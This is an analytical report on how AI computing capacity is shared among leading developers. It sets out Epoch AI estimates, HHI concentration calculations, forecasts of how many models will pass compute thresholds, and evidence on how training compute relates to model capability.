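For DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the number of chips is less of a problem than how their parent companies divide them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had about 3.42 million of them running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents out chips but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's central assumption is that DeepMind accounted for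 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Taking 46 percent of 3.42 million gives roughly 1.58 million H100e. Only the even split between cloud and other uses comes from Google. The 35 percent figure could be anywhere from 20 to 61 percent, and the 57 percent figure anywhere from 40 to 81 percent.

The evidence for these ranges is indirect. In 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion on an accounting category made up mainly of shared AI research, not far below the $19 billion OpenAI spent on all research and development. DeepMind's research therefore plausibly used about as much compute as OpenAI's. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, put DeepMind's training at about 40 percent of Google's compute. But Google Cloud uses half, so that estimate would leave only about 10 percent for search, advertising, serving DeepMind's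 models to consumers and everything else.

Meta had about 1.72 million H100e of its own running, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab used 52 percent of them, plus a small amount of rented capacity. Most of the rest ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta doesn't disclose the split. Part of the evidence is offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls its range of 33 to 80 percent "vibe-sy". That range would give the lab between about 570,000 H100e from Meta, fewer than SpaceXAI's total, and 1.38 million, more than the median estimate for Anthropic.

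These guesses affect the ranking far more than they affect the HHI. At the bottom of its interval, DeepMind would be in third place, and the HHI for the five developers would be about 2,220, the same as with the median estimate. At the top, DeepMind would be well ahead of OpenAI, but the index would rise only to about 2,450. (All HHI values here are calculations from Epoch AI's estimates, not its own results.)

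### A share of what?

An HHI of 2,220 is equivalent to about 4.5 equal-sized developers. The index is close to 2,000, the minimum for five developers, so the five were fairly evenly matched. They were about as evenly matched a year earlier, when the index was about 2,200, even though their combined capacity more than quadrupled over the year.

The index looks very different when the shares are of all the AI computing power in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a May newsletter by Josh You, estimates that companies had sold chips worth about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were in operation. The five developers used about 38 percent of that, and their squared shares add up to much less than before:

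10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

The figure of 325 leaves out whoever used the other 62 percent, so it is not an HHI for the world. If thousands of small users shared the remainder equally, the full index would be barely above 325. If one company used it all, the index would be above 4,100. Without knowing more about the remainder, we can't meaningfully convert 325 into a number of equal-sized firms (10,000 divided by 325, or about 31).

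Shares of the five developers' combined computing power help judge how closely matched they are, for example if the concern is that one might pull away from the rest. Shares of the world total indicate how much computing power the five already have and how much another company could try to obtain. At the end of 2025, more than 7 million H100e were running outside the five developers, four times OpenAI's capacity. A newcomer could not rent all of it, however, because other customers had committed to much of it in long contracts.

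The world total is also uncertain. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were in operation, and the same five estimates would add up to 51 percent. That figure is too high, because a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. Estimates of the number of chips sold can also change. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that the estimate for Trainium2 chips had been cut from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published figures.

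Both calculations also leave out Chinese developers. AI Chip Users began with the largest American developers because its researchers knew that part of the industry better (Epoch AI, 2026). The omission has a limited effect on the index. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100e, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. The HHI would be about 1,840 among six developers if one Chinese developer had used all the Chinese-owned compute, and about 1,680 among ten if five had shared it equally. Chinese companies also need chips for other purposes, so the true index is probably between 1,680 and 2,220.

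### Owning chips and using them

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to a fuller analysis by Epoch AI. Its short summary gives a slightly lower figure of two-thirds. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Meta roughly a tenth. Even if Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle divided the rest of the 71 percent equally, the five owners' squared shares would add up to about 1,150, more than three times the 325 for the five developers.

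Anthropic, like OpenAI, rents nearly all its chips. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Neither ownership nor use is enough to tell who can train a leading model, as one of Anthropic's rentals illustrates. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Over a year, that would be more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 made up almost half of SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

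SpaceX still owned Colossus 1, so the ownership figures didn't change, but Anthropic could now train models there and SpaceXAI no longer could. If we move 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 estimates, SpaceXAI's share of the five falls from 10 to 5 percent, Anthropic's rises from 19 to 24 percent, and the HHI rises from 2,220 to 2,350.

The computing power a developer uses is a better guide than the computing power it owns to whether it can train a model now, provided the figures are recent. But a developer that rents can lose access when its contract ends. This risk matters most when the owner competes with the renter, as SpaceX, Google and Amazon all do with Anthropic.

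SpaceX had enough new capacity at Colossus 2 to make up for the loss. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had access to about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, more than it had before the deal. SpaceX then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month, starting in October. If those are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with about $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. A developer able to pay a high price can evidently obtain a great deal of extra compute within months.

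Anthropic also wants to depend less on its competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus included plans for its own data centres. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, partners would supply the buildings and power and run the sites, while Anthropic leased the computing capacity. Anthropic would have more control over the chips it uses but might not own them, so ownership figures may become even less informative about who can use the chips.

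### How much of the capacity goes into training?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024. Serving users took $1.8 billion, and research and development took the other $5 billion. Of that $5 billion, about $500 million went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. Final training was about 7 percent of the $6.8 billion, and experiments, unreleased models and other research were about 66 percent.

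The breakdown is rough. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. Final training runs tend to use chips more fully than experiments do, so their share of FLOP was probably higher than their 7 percent share of spending.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure fits the theory that companies behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because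 they can copy what has worked for the leaders, but much of it depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Z.ai's figure doesn't really fit the theory.

By 2025, research and development took only about half of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its compute budget on research and development that year, or $4.1 billion of $6.8 billion. Anthropic's share rose in the first half of 2026, when at least 66 percent of its $8.9 billion in compute spending went to training, research and internal use, by Tom's Hardware's calculation.

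These differences change how the two companies compare. Applying the 2025 percentages to their December capacity gives OpenAI about 870,000 H100e for research and development and Anthropic about 710,000. By this estimate, Anthropic had only 68 percent of OpenAI's total capacity but 82 percent of its research and development capacity.

Even the ranking of developers by compute used in final training runs is uncertain. If OpenAI used 9.6 percent of its research capacity for these runs, as it did in 2024 measured by spending, and Anthropic used 22.6 percent, as MiniMax did, then Anthropic would have used almost twice as much compute for them as OpenAI, about 160,000 H100e against 84,000. We have no particular reason to think that Anthropic resembles MiniMax, but no public figure rules it out. We therefore cannot work out each developer's share of frontier training compute from its share of capacity.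 We also cannot get it by adding up known training runs, because too many recent ones have no estimate.

A developer's computing capacity helps to establish how large a training run it could have done. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If chips achieve 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, SpaceXAI, which had the least capacity of the five developers, could have matched that run in about 24 days with all its capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have needed a little over eight days, or twelve weeks with a tenth of its chips. A single run also needs fast connections between chips, which a fleet spread over many sites may not provide. Even so, all five developers very likely had enough compute for a run of this size. More capacity doesn't always lead to larger runs. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, but GPT-5, which it released that year, had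 a smaller training run than GPT-4.5.

### Will the leaders take a larger share?

In May 2026, Josh You argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably use a growing share of the world's compute over the next few years. OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. He thought Anthropic was probably growing even faster. Both companies had rapidly rising revenue to pay for more compute, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. The large cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by only about 70 percent a year, which he expected to double or triple the world's compute.

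The later estimates in AI Chip Users support the first part of this argument. Anthropic's median estimate grew 5.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold. The total for all five developers grew 4.2-fold, so if the world's operating stock tripled, their combined share rose from a little over a quarter to 38 percent. Much of this increase depends on the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI extrapolated from even less information than it had for 2025.

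He illustrated what could happen next with a simple calculation. Suppose the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

Share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The developer's share reaches 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. It would pass 100 percent after about five years and seven months, which is impossible, so one of the growth rates has to change before then. If all five developers quadrupled their capacity each year, their combined share would rise from 38 percent to 100 percent in about three years and four months.

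This scenario would also remove most of the difference between the two measures of concentration, because the five developers would hold almost all of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic followed it from their December 2025 estimates while the other three kept a constant share of the world's compute, the HHI among the five would be about 3,430 after five years. Their squared shares of the world total would sum to about 3,240, ten times the current figure.

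He warned that there was too little data to establish a trend, and he did not present the calculation as a forecast. Long contracts already cover much of the world's compute, so winning it from other customers could be slow and expensive. Google and Meta might keep up, and demand for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could draw compute elsewhere.

The most important limit he names is the growth of the world's total compute. Once the top developers use most of it, they can grow only as fast as that total. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. To keep the leaders growing fourfold, that spending would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. He thought this would be feasible only if AI began to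 speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' growth would have to slow, although their capacity could keep increasing for years.

Evidence from later in 2026 mostly fits his expectation for the near term. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If it spends as much in the fourth, its total for 2026 will be about $29 billion. That would be 58 percent of OpenAI's planned $50 billion, up from 42 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2025.

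Higher spending doesn't guarantee a larger share, though. Hourly GPU rental prices had already risen about 30 percent in 2026 when he wrote, so some of the extra spending may not have bought more compute. Supply was also growing quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for any developer's entire capacity at the end of 2025. If the rest of the industry speeds up similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep quadrupling their capacity without increasing their share of the world total by much.

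## How will the number of models above a threshold grow?

In spring 2025, two groups of researchers forecast how many AI models would pass fixed compute thresholds. Only one or two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then. One group expected about 24 by the end of 2026 and the other about 30, and both expected the total to grow by more each year after that. These totals are a poor measure of concentration because a fixed threshold gets easier to pass as computing power grows. The number of models close in compute to the largest training run is a better measure, and both groups expected it to change much less.

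### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the higher forecast. It first projects the largest training run of each future year from a developer's hardware spending, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the run. At the start of 2025, a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, including servers and networking, that buys about 83,000 chips. If they run at half their maximum 16-bit speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, fairly close to the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

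The other three inputs describe the rest of the field: the number of notable models released each year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run, and how compute has varied between models in the past. From 2010 to 2024, a few models each year came close to the largest run and many used far less compute. Epoch AI keeps the general shape of this distribution but adjusts it until the chosen number of models falls within a factor of ten of the largest run. It then draws a random compute value for each notable model expected that year and counts how many exceed the threshold. Models that build on an earlier training run don't count separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, count as one.

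Epoch AI ran the projection for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, investment levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the aggressive scenario, AI is very profitable and many developers train models near the largest size. Training all those models would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, several times the total Epoch AI expected AI data centres to have. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

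The historical data are little help in choosing between estimates of 3 and 11 models near the frontier. Three is the median for past years, while 11 comes from extending a weak upward trend of 11 percent a year.

The gap between 61 and 528 also reflects changes in investment and the total number of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of concentration. When Epoch AI varied one input at a time, the number of models near the largest run strongly affected the count above 10^26 FLOP in the first years but had relatively little effect by 2030. By then, the largest run in the median scenario would be more than a thousand times the threshold, so a developer could pass 10^26 FLOP while still far from the frontier.

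### Dividing up the total

Kumar and Manning, who published their forecast a month earlier, worked in the opposite direction by starting with all the compute used for AI and dividing it among models.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in compute used to train notable models from 2017 to 2023 and the 3.4-fold annual growth in all AI compute that Romeo Dean forecast for the AI 2027 project. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight and acknowledged that this was subjective. Equal weights would have raised their median for models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 from 81 to 101.

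Next they set aside 40 percent of the total for training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Both shares are far higher than the roughly 7 percent of compute spending that OpenAI put into final training runs in 2024. The forecast still closely matched the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, so errors elsewhere may have offset the high share. But if developers move compute from training to serving users faster than expected, the forecast will be too high.

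Finally they spread the training compute over models of different sizes, using a pattern that had held each year from 2017 to 2023:

Share of compute spent on models up to size m = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and k was between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models below a tenth of the largest run receive 10 percent of the total compute. Kumar and Manning then drew models at random from each size range until they had used up that range's compute.

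They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The table gives their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
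| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026 but diverge after that. Epoch AI expected about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, while Kumar and Manning did not expect that many until the end of that year. Both groups extrapolated from the same Epoch AI database of notable models, so their agreement about 2026 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

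### The largest-model share

To turn total training compute into a number of models, Kumar and Manning had to decide how large the largest model would be. They used the largest-model share, the percentage of a year's training compute that goes into the largest model. It was 46 percent in 2020, when the largest model was OpenAI's GPT-3, and 15 percent in 2022, when the largest was Google's Minerva.

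They also treat this share as a measure of concentration. If the largest model took 50 percent of the year's compute, at most two developers could have trained a model that size, compared with twenty if it took 5 percent. Because they expected more developers to train models at the largest scale, they gave low shares more weight in their forecast for 2025 to 2028. The midpoint of their distribution is about 16 percent, which would allow at most six developers. In Epoch AI's median scenario, total training compute is five times the largest run, which implies a share of about 20 percent.

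Kumar and Manning note that their reading assumes no developer trains more than one model of that size. If one company trained two equal models and nobody else trained any, the share would be 50 percent, suggesting room for two developers, but the HHI would be 10,000. The compute outside the largest model may also be spread across dozens of small developers, none of which could train a model that large alone. "Twenty could" therefore means only that there was enough compute for twenty, if someone had divided it that way.

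The share is also very unstable. In Kumar and Manning's figures, it was 37 percent in 2023 and about 10 percent in 2024. For early 2025, we can make a rough estimate from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Seven models from the first half of that year have a compute figure, and Grok-3 accounts for 56 percent of their total. If GPT-4.5 used 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as its reported hardware suggests, Grok-3's share falls to 45 percent. The share probably swung because many developers released models of about GPT-4's size in 2024, and then xAI made one that was much larger. That is more likely than the literal reading, in which the frontier had room for two developers in 2023, ten in 2024 and one or two in early 2025.

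The measure also covers only released models, so it is a poor guide to how many developers could have trained the largest one. According to the median estimates in AI Chip Users, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic each had at least as much computing capacity as xAI at the end of 2024, shortly before xAI released Grok-3. By total capacity, five developers could have trained a model of that size, though the other four may not have had enough chips in one place. Based on the largest-model share, the count would be only one or two.

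### Why a fixed threshold ages

The same forecast looks very different with a frontier-relative threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 7 at the end of 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028. Their median forecast for the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays between 14 and 16 a year.

This stability follows almost directly from their assumptions. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run receive 90 percent of the year's compute. A typical model in that range, halfway between the two ends on a logarithmic scale, uses about 0.32 times as much compute as the largest. The number of models is then roughly:

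(0.9 × total compute) ÷ (0.32 × largest-model share × total compute) ≈ 2.8 ÷ largest-model share

The total cancels out, so the number of models doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. If the largest model's share is 5 percent, there are about 56 models. A share of 20 percent gives 14, and 50 percent gives five or six. Kumar and Manning drew the share from the same distribution every year, so they were bound to get a nearly constant number. Their result of 14 to 16 models a year is therefore not independent evidence that concentration will stay the same.

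The calculation still helps interpret the count above a fixed threshold. The forecast holds concentration roughly constant, yet the total above 10^26 FLOP grows more than elevenfold in three years. The effect is even clearer in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, where only three models a year come close to the largest run and the total still reaches 61. A rising count therefore shows that the threshold has become outdated, but not that more developers have reached the frontier.

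Changing the assumption about concentration also has only a modest effect on the count above a fixed threshold. When Kumar and Manning gave equal weight to all largest-model shares between 5 and 50 percent, which makes high shares more common, their median estimate of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 fell from 81 to 68. That drop is small compared with the 90 percent interval of 45 to 148, so an observer who learned the true count in 2028 could infer very little about concentration.

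Counting models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute avoids this problem, but the count depends heavily on the estimate for that one run. Before Grok-3, the largest model with a figure on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Every earlier model on the list exceeds that. Grok-3 raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the only earlier model with a figure still above it. If Grok-3's compute were half of Epoch AI's estimate, several others would pass again.

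The two forecasts also disagree more about this number, which matters more for concentration, than about the fixed count. Epoch AI's median of 11 models in 2030 and its annual growth rate of 11 percent imply about seven models in 2026, roughly half of Kumar and Manning's 15.

### How well did the methods predict the past?

Epoch AI tested its method by giving it only older data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many models would pass each of the four highest thresholds in 2024, and was off by an average of five models. Using data up to 2019, before GPT-3, it was off by 8.5. An error of five is tolerable at a threshold like 10^25 FLOP, where the count rose by about 20 in 2024, but it would make the prediction useless at a threshold that only a handful of models pass. The test also skipped part of the method, because Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving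 it from investment, hardware prices and the length of training runs.

Kumar and Manning compared their method's estimates with the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, using three fixed and three frontier-relative thresholds. All 24 counts fell inside their 90 percent intervals, which they consider strong support for the forecast. However, they had chosen the ranges for k and the largest-model share using data from those same years, which weakens the test. Some of the intervals were also very wide. For 2021, they estimated that between 5 and 34 models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a median of 9, and the actual number was 19.

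Their figure for the end of 2024 is better evidence, since they fitted the method without that year's data. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. The test was not fully independent, though, because they set the size of the year's largest model to match the estimate for GPT-4o.

### Were the forecasts for 2026 right?

The end of 2026 is close, but too few developers disclose enough to tell whether about 24 or 30 models have passed 10^26 FLOP. Only three models (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4) have a known estimate above the threshold, or four counting GPT-4.5. Either count is well below 12, the lower bound of Kumar and Manning's interval, but the true number could be higher.

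In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 AI systems, chosen for their importance and the data available on them, to find out whether the public record could support forecasts of AI progress. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system from 2026. The sample is not a full list of releases, but it includes the kind of model that would settle how the number above a threshold is growing. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its AI Index, reports that several of the most resource-intensive systems now come without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations, which outsiders need to estimate compute.

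Costa also warns against treating the missing values as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. Filling the gaps with the average of the known models would probably make the count too low, since the leading developers with the most chips publish the least.

The developers' computing capacity gives a rough check on whether the forecasts were feasible. The five developers in AI Chip Users had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Suppose they devoted 7 percent of it to final training runs for a year, matching the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to such runs in 2024, and their chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed. They could then do about 53 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 24 runs averaging 2.2 × 10^26. They therefore had enough chips to reach either forecast, though nobody outside the companies knows whether they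 used them that way.

Most of the trends behind the forecasts have held up. Epoch AI reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year, slightly faster than the 4.6-fold growth in its projection. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, compared with the 30 percent Epoch AI had assumed.

There is good reason to suspect the count is lower than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers had found that further training for reasoning improved their models at much lower cost. They were also short of chips. Josh You estimated that a 10^27 FLOP pretraining run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and he did not expect a new run of that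 size before 2027. If developers released several improved versions of one pretrained model instead of training new ones, both forecasts would overstate the number of new training runs.

Such a pause would instead raise a frontier-relative count. If the largest run stops growing for a year or two, smaller developers can come within a factor of ten of it, and the field looks more open even though the leaders have lost no capacity. Kumar and Manning's median of two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 suggested that a long pause was unlikely, although their interval included zero.

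Both forecasts count models, not developers, and Epoch AI names forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. Today's ratio of developers to models can't reliably fill this gap, because established companies release new models every year and would probably account for much of the increase. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP came from twelve developers, so the same ratio would turn 165 models into 60 developers, which is probably too many.

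## Does more compute mean a more capable model?

When a developer trains several models with the same methods, the ones with more compute are more capable, by a fairly predictable amount. Compute is a much less reliable guide when the models come from different developers or different years. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than xAI's Grok 4 from six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took little more than 1 percent as much compute as training Grok 4.

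### The case for compute

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. The loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

Loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the rest of the loss, so each gain is smaller than the last. By this formula, going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.26, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by 0.04.

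A lower loss doesn't directly show what a model can do, so Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it, and sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

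Model families from 2023 allow a fairly clean test, because within each family the developer and its methods stay the same while compute changes. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Meta's Llama 2-70B has five times the compute of Llama 2-13B and scores 8 points higher. Alibaba's Qwen-14B has 2.5 times the compute of Qwen-7B and scores 6 points higher. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, has almost five times the compute of Yi-6B and scores 13 points higher. If these gains continued at the same rate, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 11 points for Llama 2, 15 for Qwen and 20 for Yi. Epoch AI is confident about the compute of all six models. It estimated the compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores, so comparing compute with scores for those models would be circular.

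Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term captures a company's own know-how, and the model term captures whatever remains. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would raise a score from 50 to 69 percent.

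Compute explained 32 percent of the differences in capability among all 809 models, and 45 percent among the major developers' models. Across the full set, the developer's know-how explained 14 percent, and nearly half was specific to the individual model. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

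Compute mattered more for the best models. The best model in the first part of the sample, Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best in the last part, GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the extra compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than this. Shared progress and OpenAI's know-how added a little, but GPT-4.5 scored much lower than a typical OpenAI model with that much compute would have.

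That last finding probably results from an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. The figure used, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is some 15 times the middle estimate of 2.6 × 10^26 based on the model's reported hardware. With the lower figure and the same coefficient, compute would account for about 80 percent of the improvement, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* supports the lower figure. It extrapolates from eight Llama 3 models, assumes that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 performed as well as the trend predicts or better.

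Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute drives the frontier, and they got similar results without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes rough estimates for closed models. A bigger limitation is that their data show little about the leading developers' know-how. They estimate that Microsoft's models used compute 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margins of error are so wide that the advantage could be zero.

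The benefit of compute also seems smaller for large models. Among the major developers, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.0 in the smaller half of their models, but by only 1.6 in the larger half. This may be a real decline in returns, or errors in the compute figures for large closed models may hide part of the effect.

### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

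Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5 and performed better than it.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in how developers train models. They used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves. Around September 2024, they found a way to get much more out of post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that developers could then match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200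 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more training problems, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch AI therefore expected the drop in compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. That prediction remains unconfirmed, because Grok 4 was still the largest training run with a public compute estimate when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

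Epoch AI's figures don't quite fit its account. It lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4.5. If the higher estimate for GPT-4.5, based on its hardware, is right, GPT-5 used about a quarter as much compute.

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to interpret. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token covers pretraining but leaves out most of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Even when an estimate includes that compute, a small increase can improve capability a lot. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 used only about 20 percent more compute than its base model, DeepSeek-V3, but scores 9 points higher on the ECI. At the rate of the 2023 families, 20 percent more compute would have added 1 or 2 points.

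Reasoning models also use extra compute each time they answer, which estimates of training compute don't include. Gundlach and colleagues cite a model in which training compute and answering compute are interchangeable, so a developer could halve the first, double the second and get the same performance. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute accounts for only part of that difference.

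### Strong models with little compute

The effect of better methods is easiest to see in models whose developers publish enough for a good estimate of training compute. Many of these developers are Chinese. This table uses Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
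| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, although DeepSeek had 21 more months of published research to learn from. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute, only three months after Claude's release. But both DeepSeek models were behind the best model available when they came out. OpenAI's o1 was already almost 10 points ahead of V3 when DeepSeek released it.

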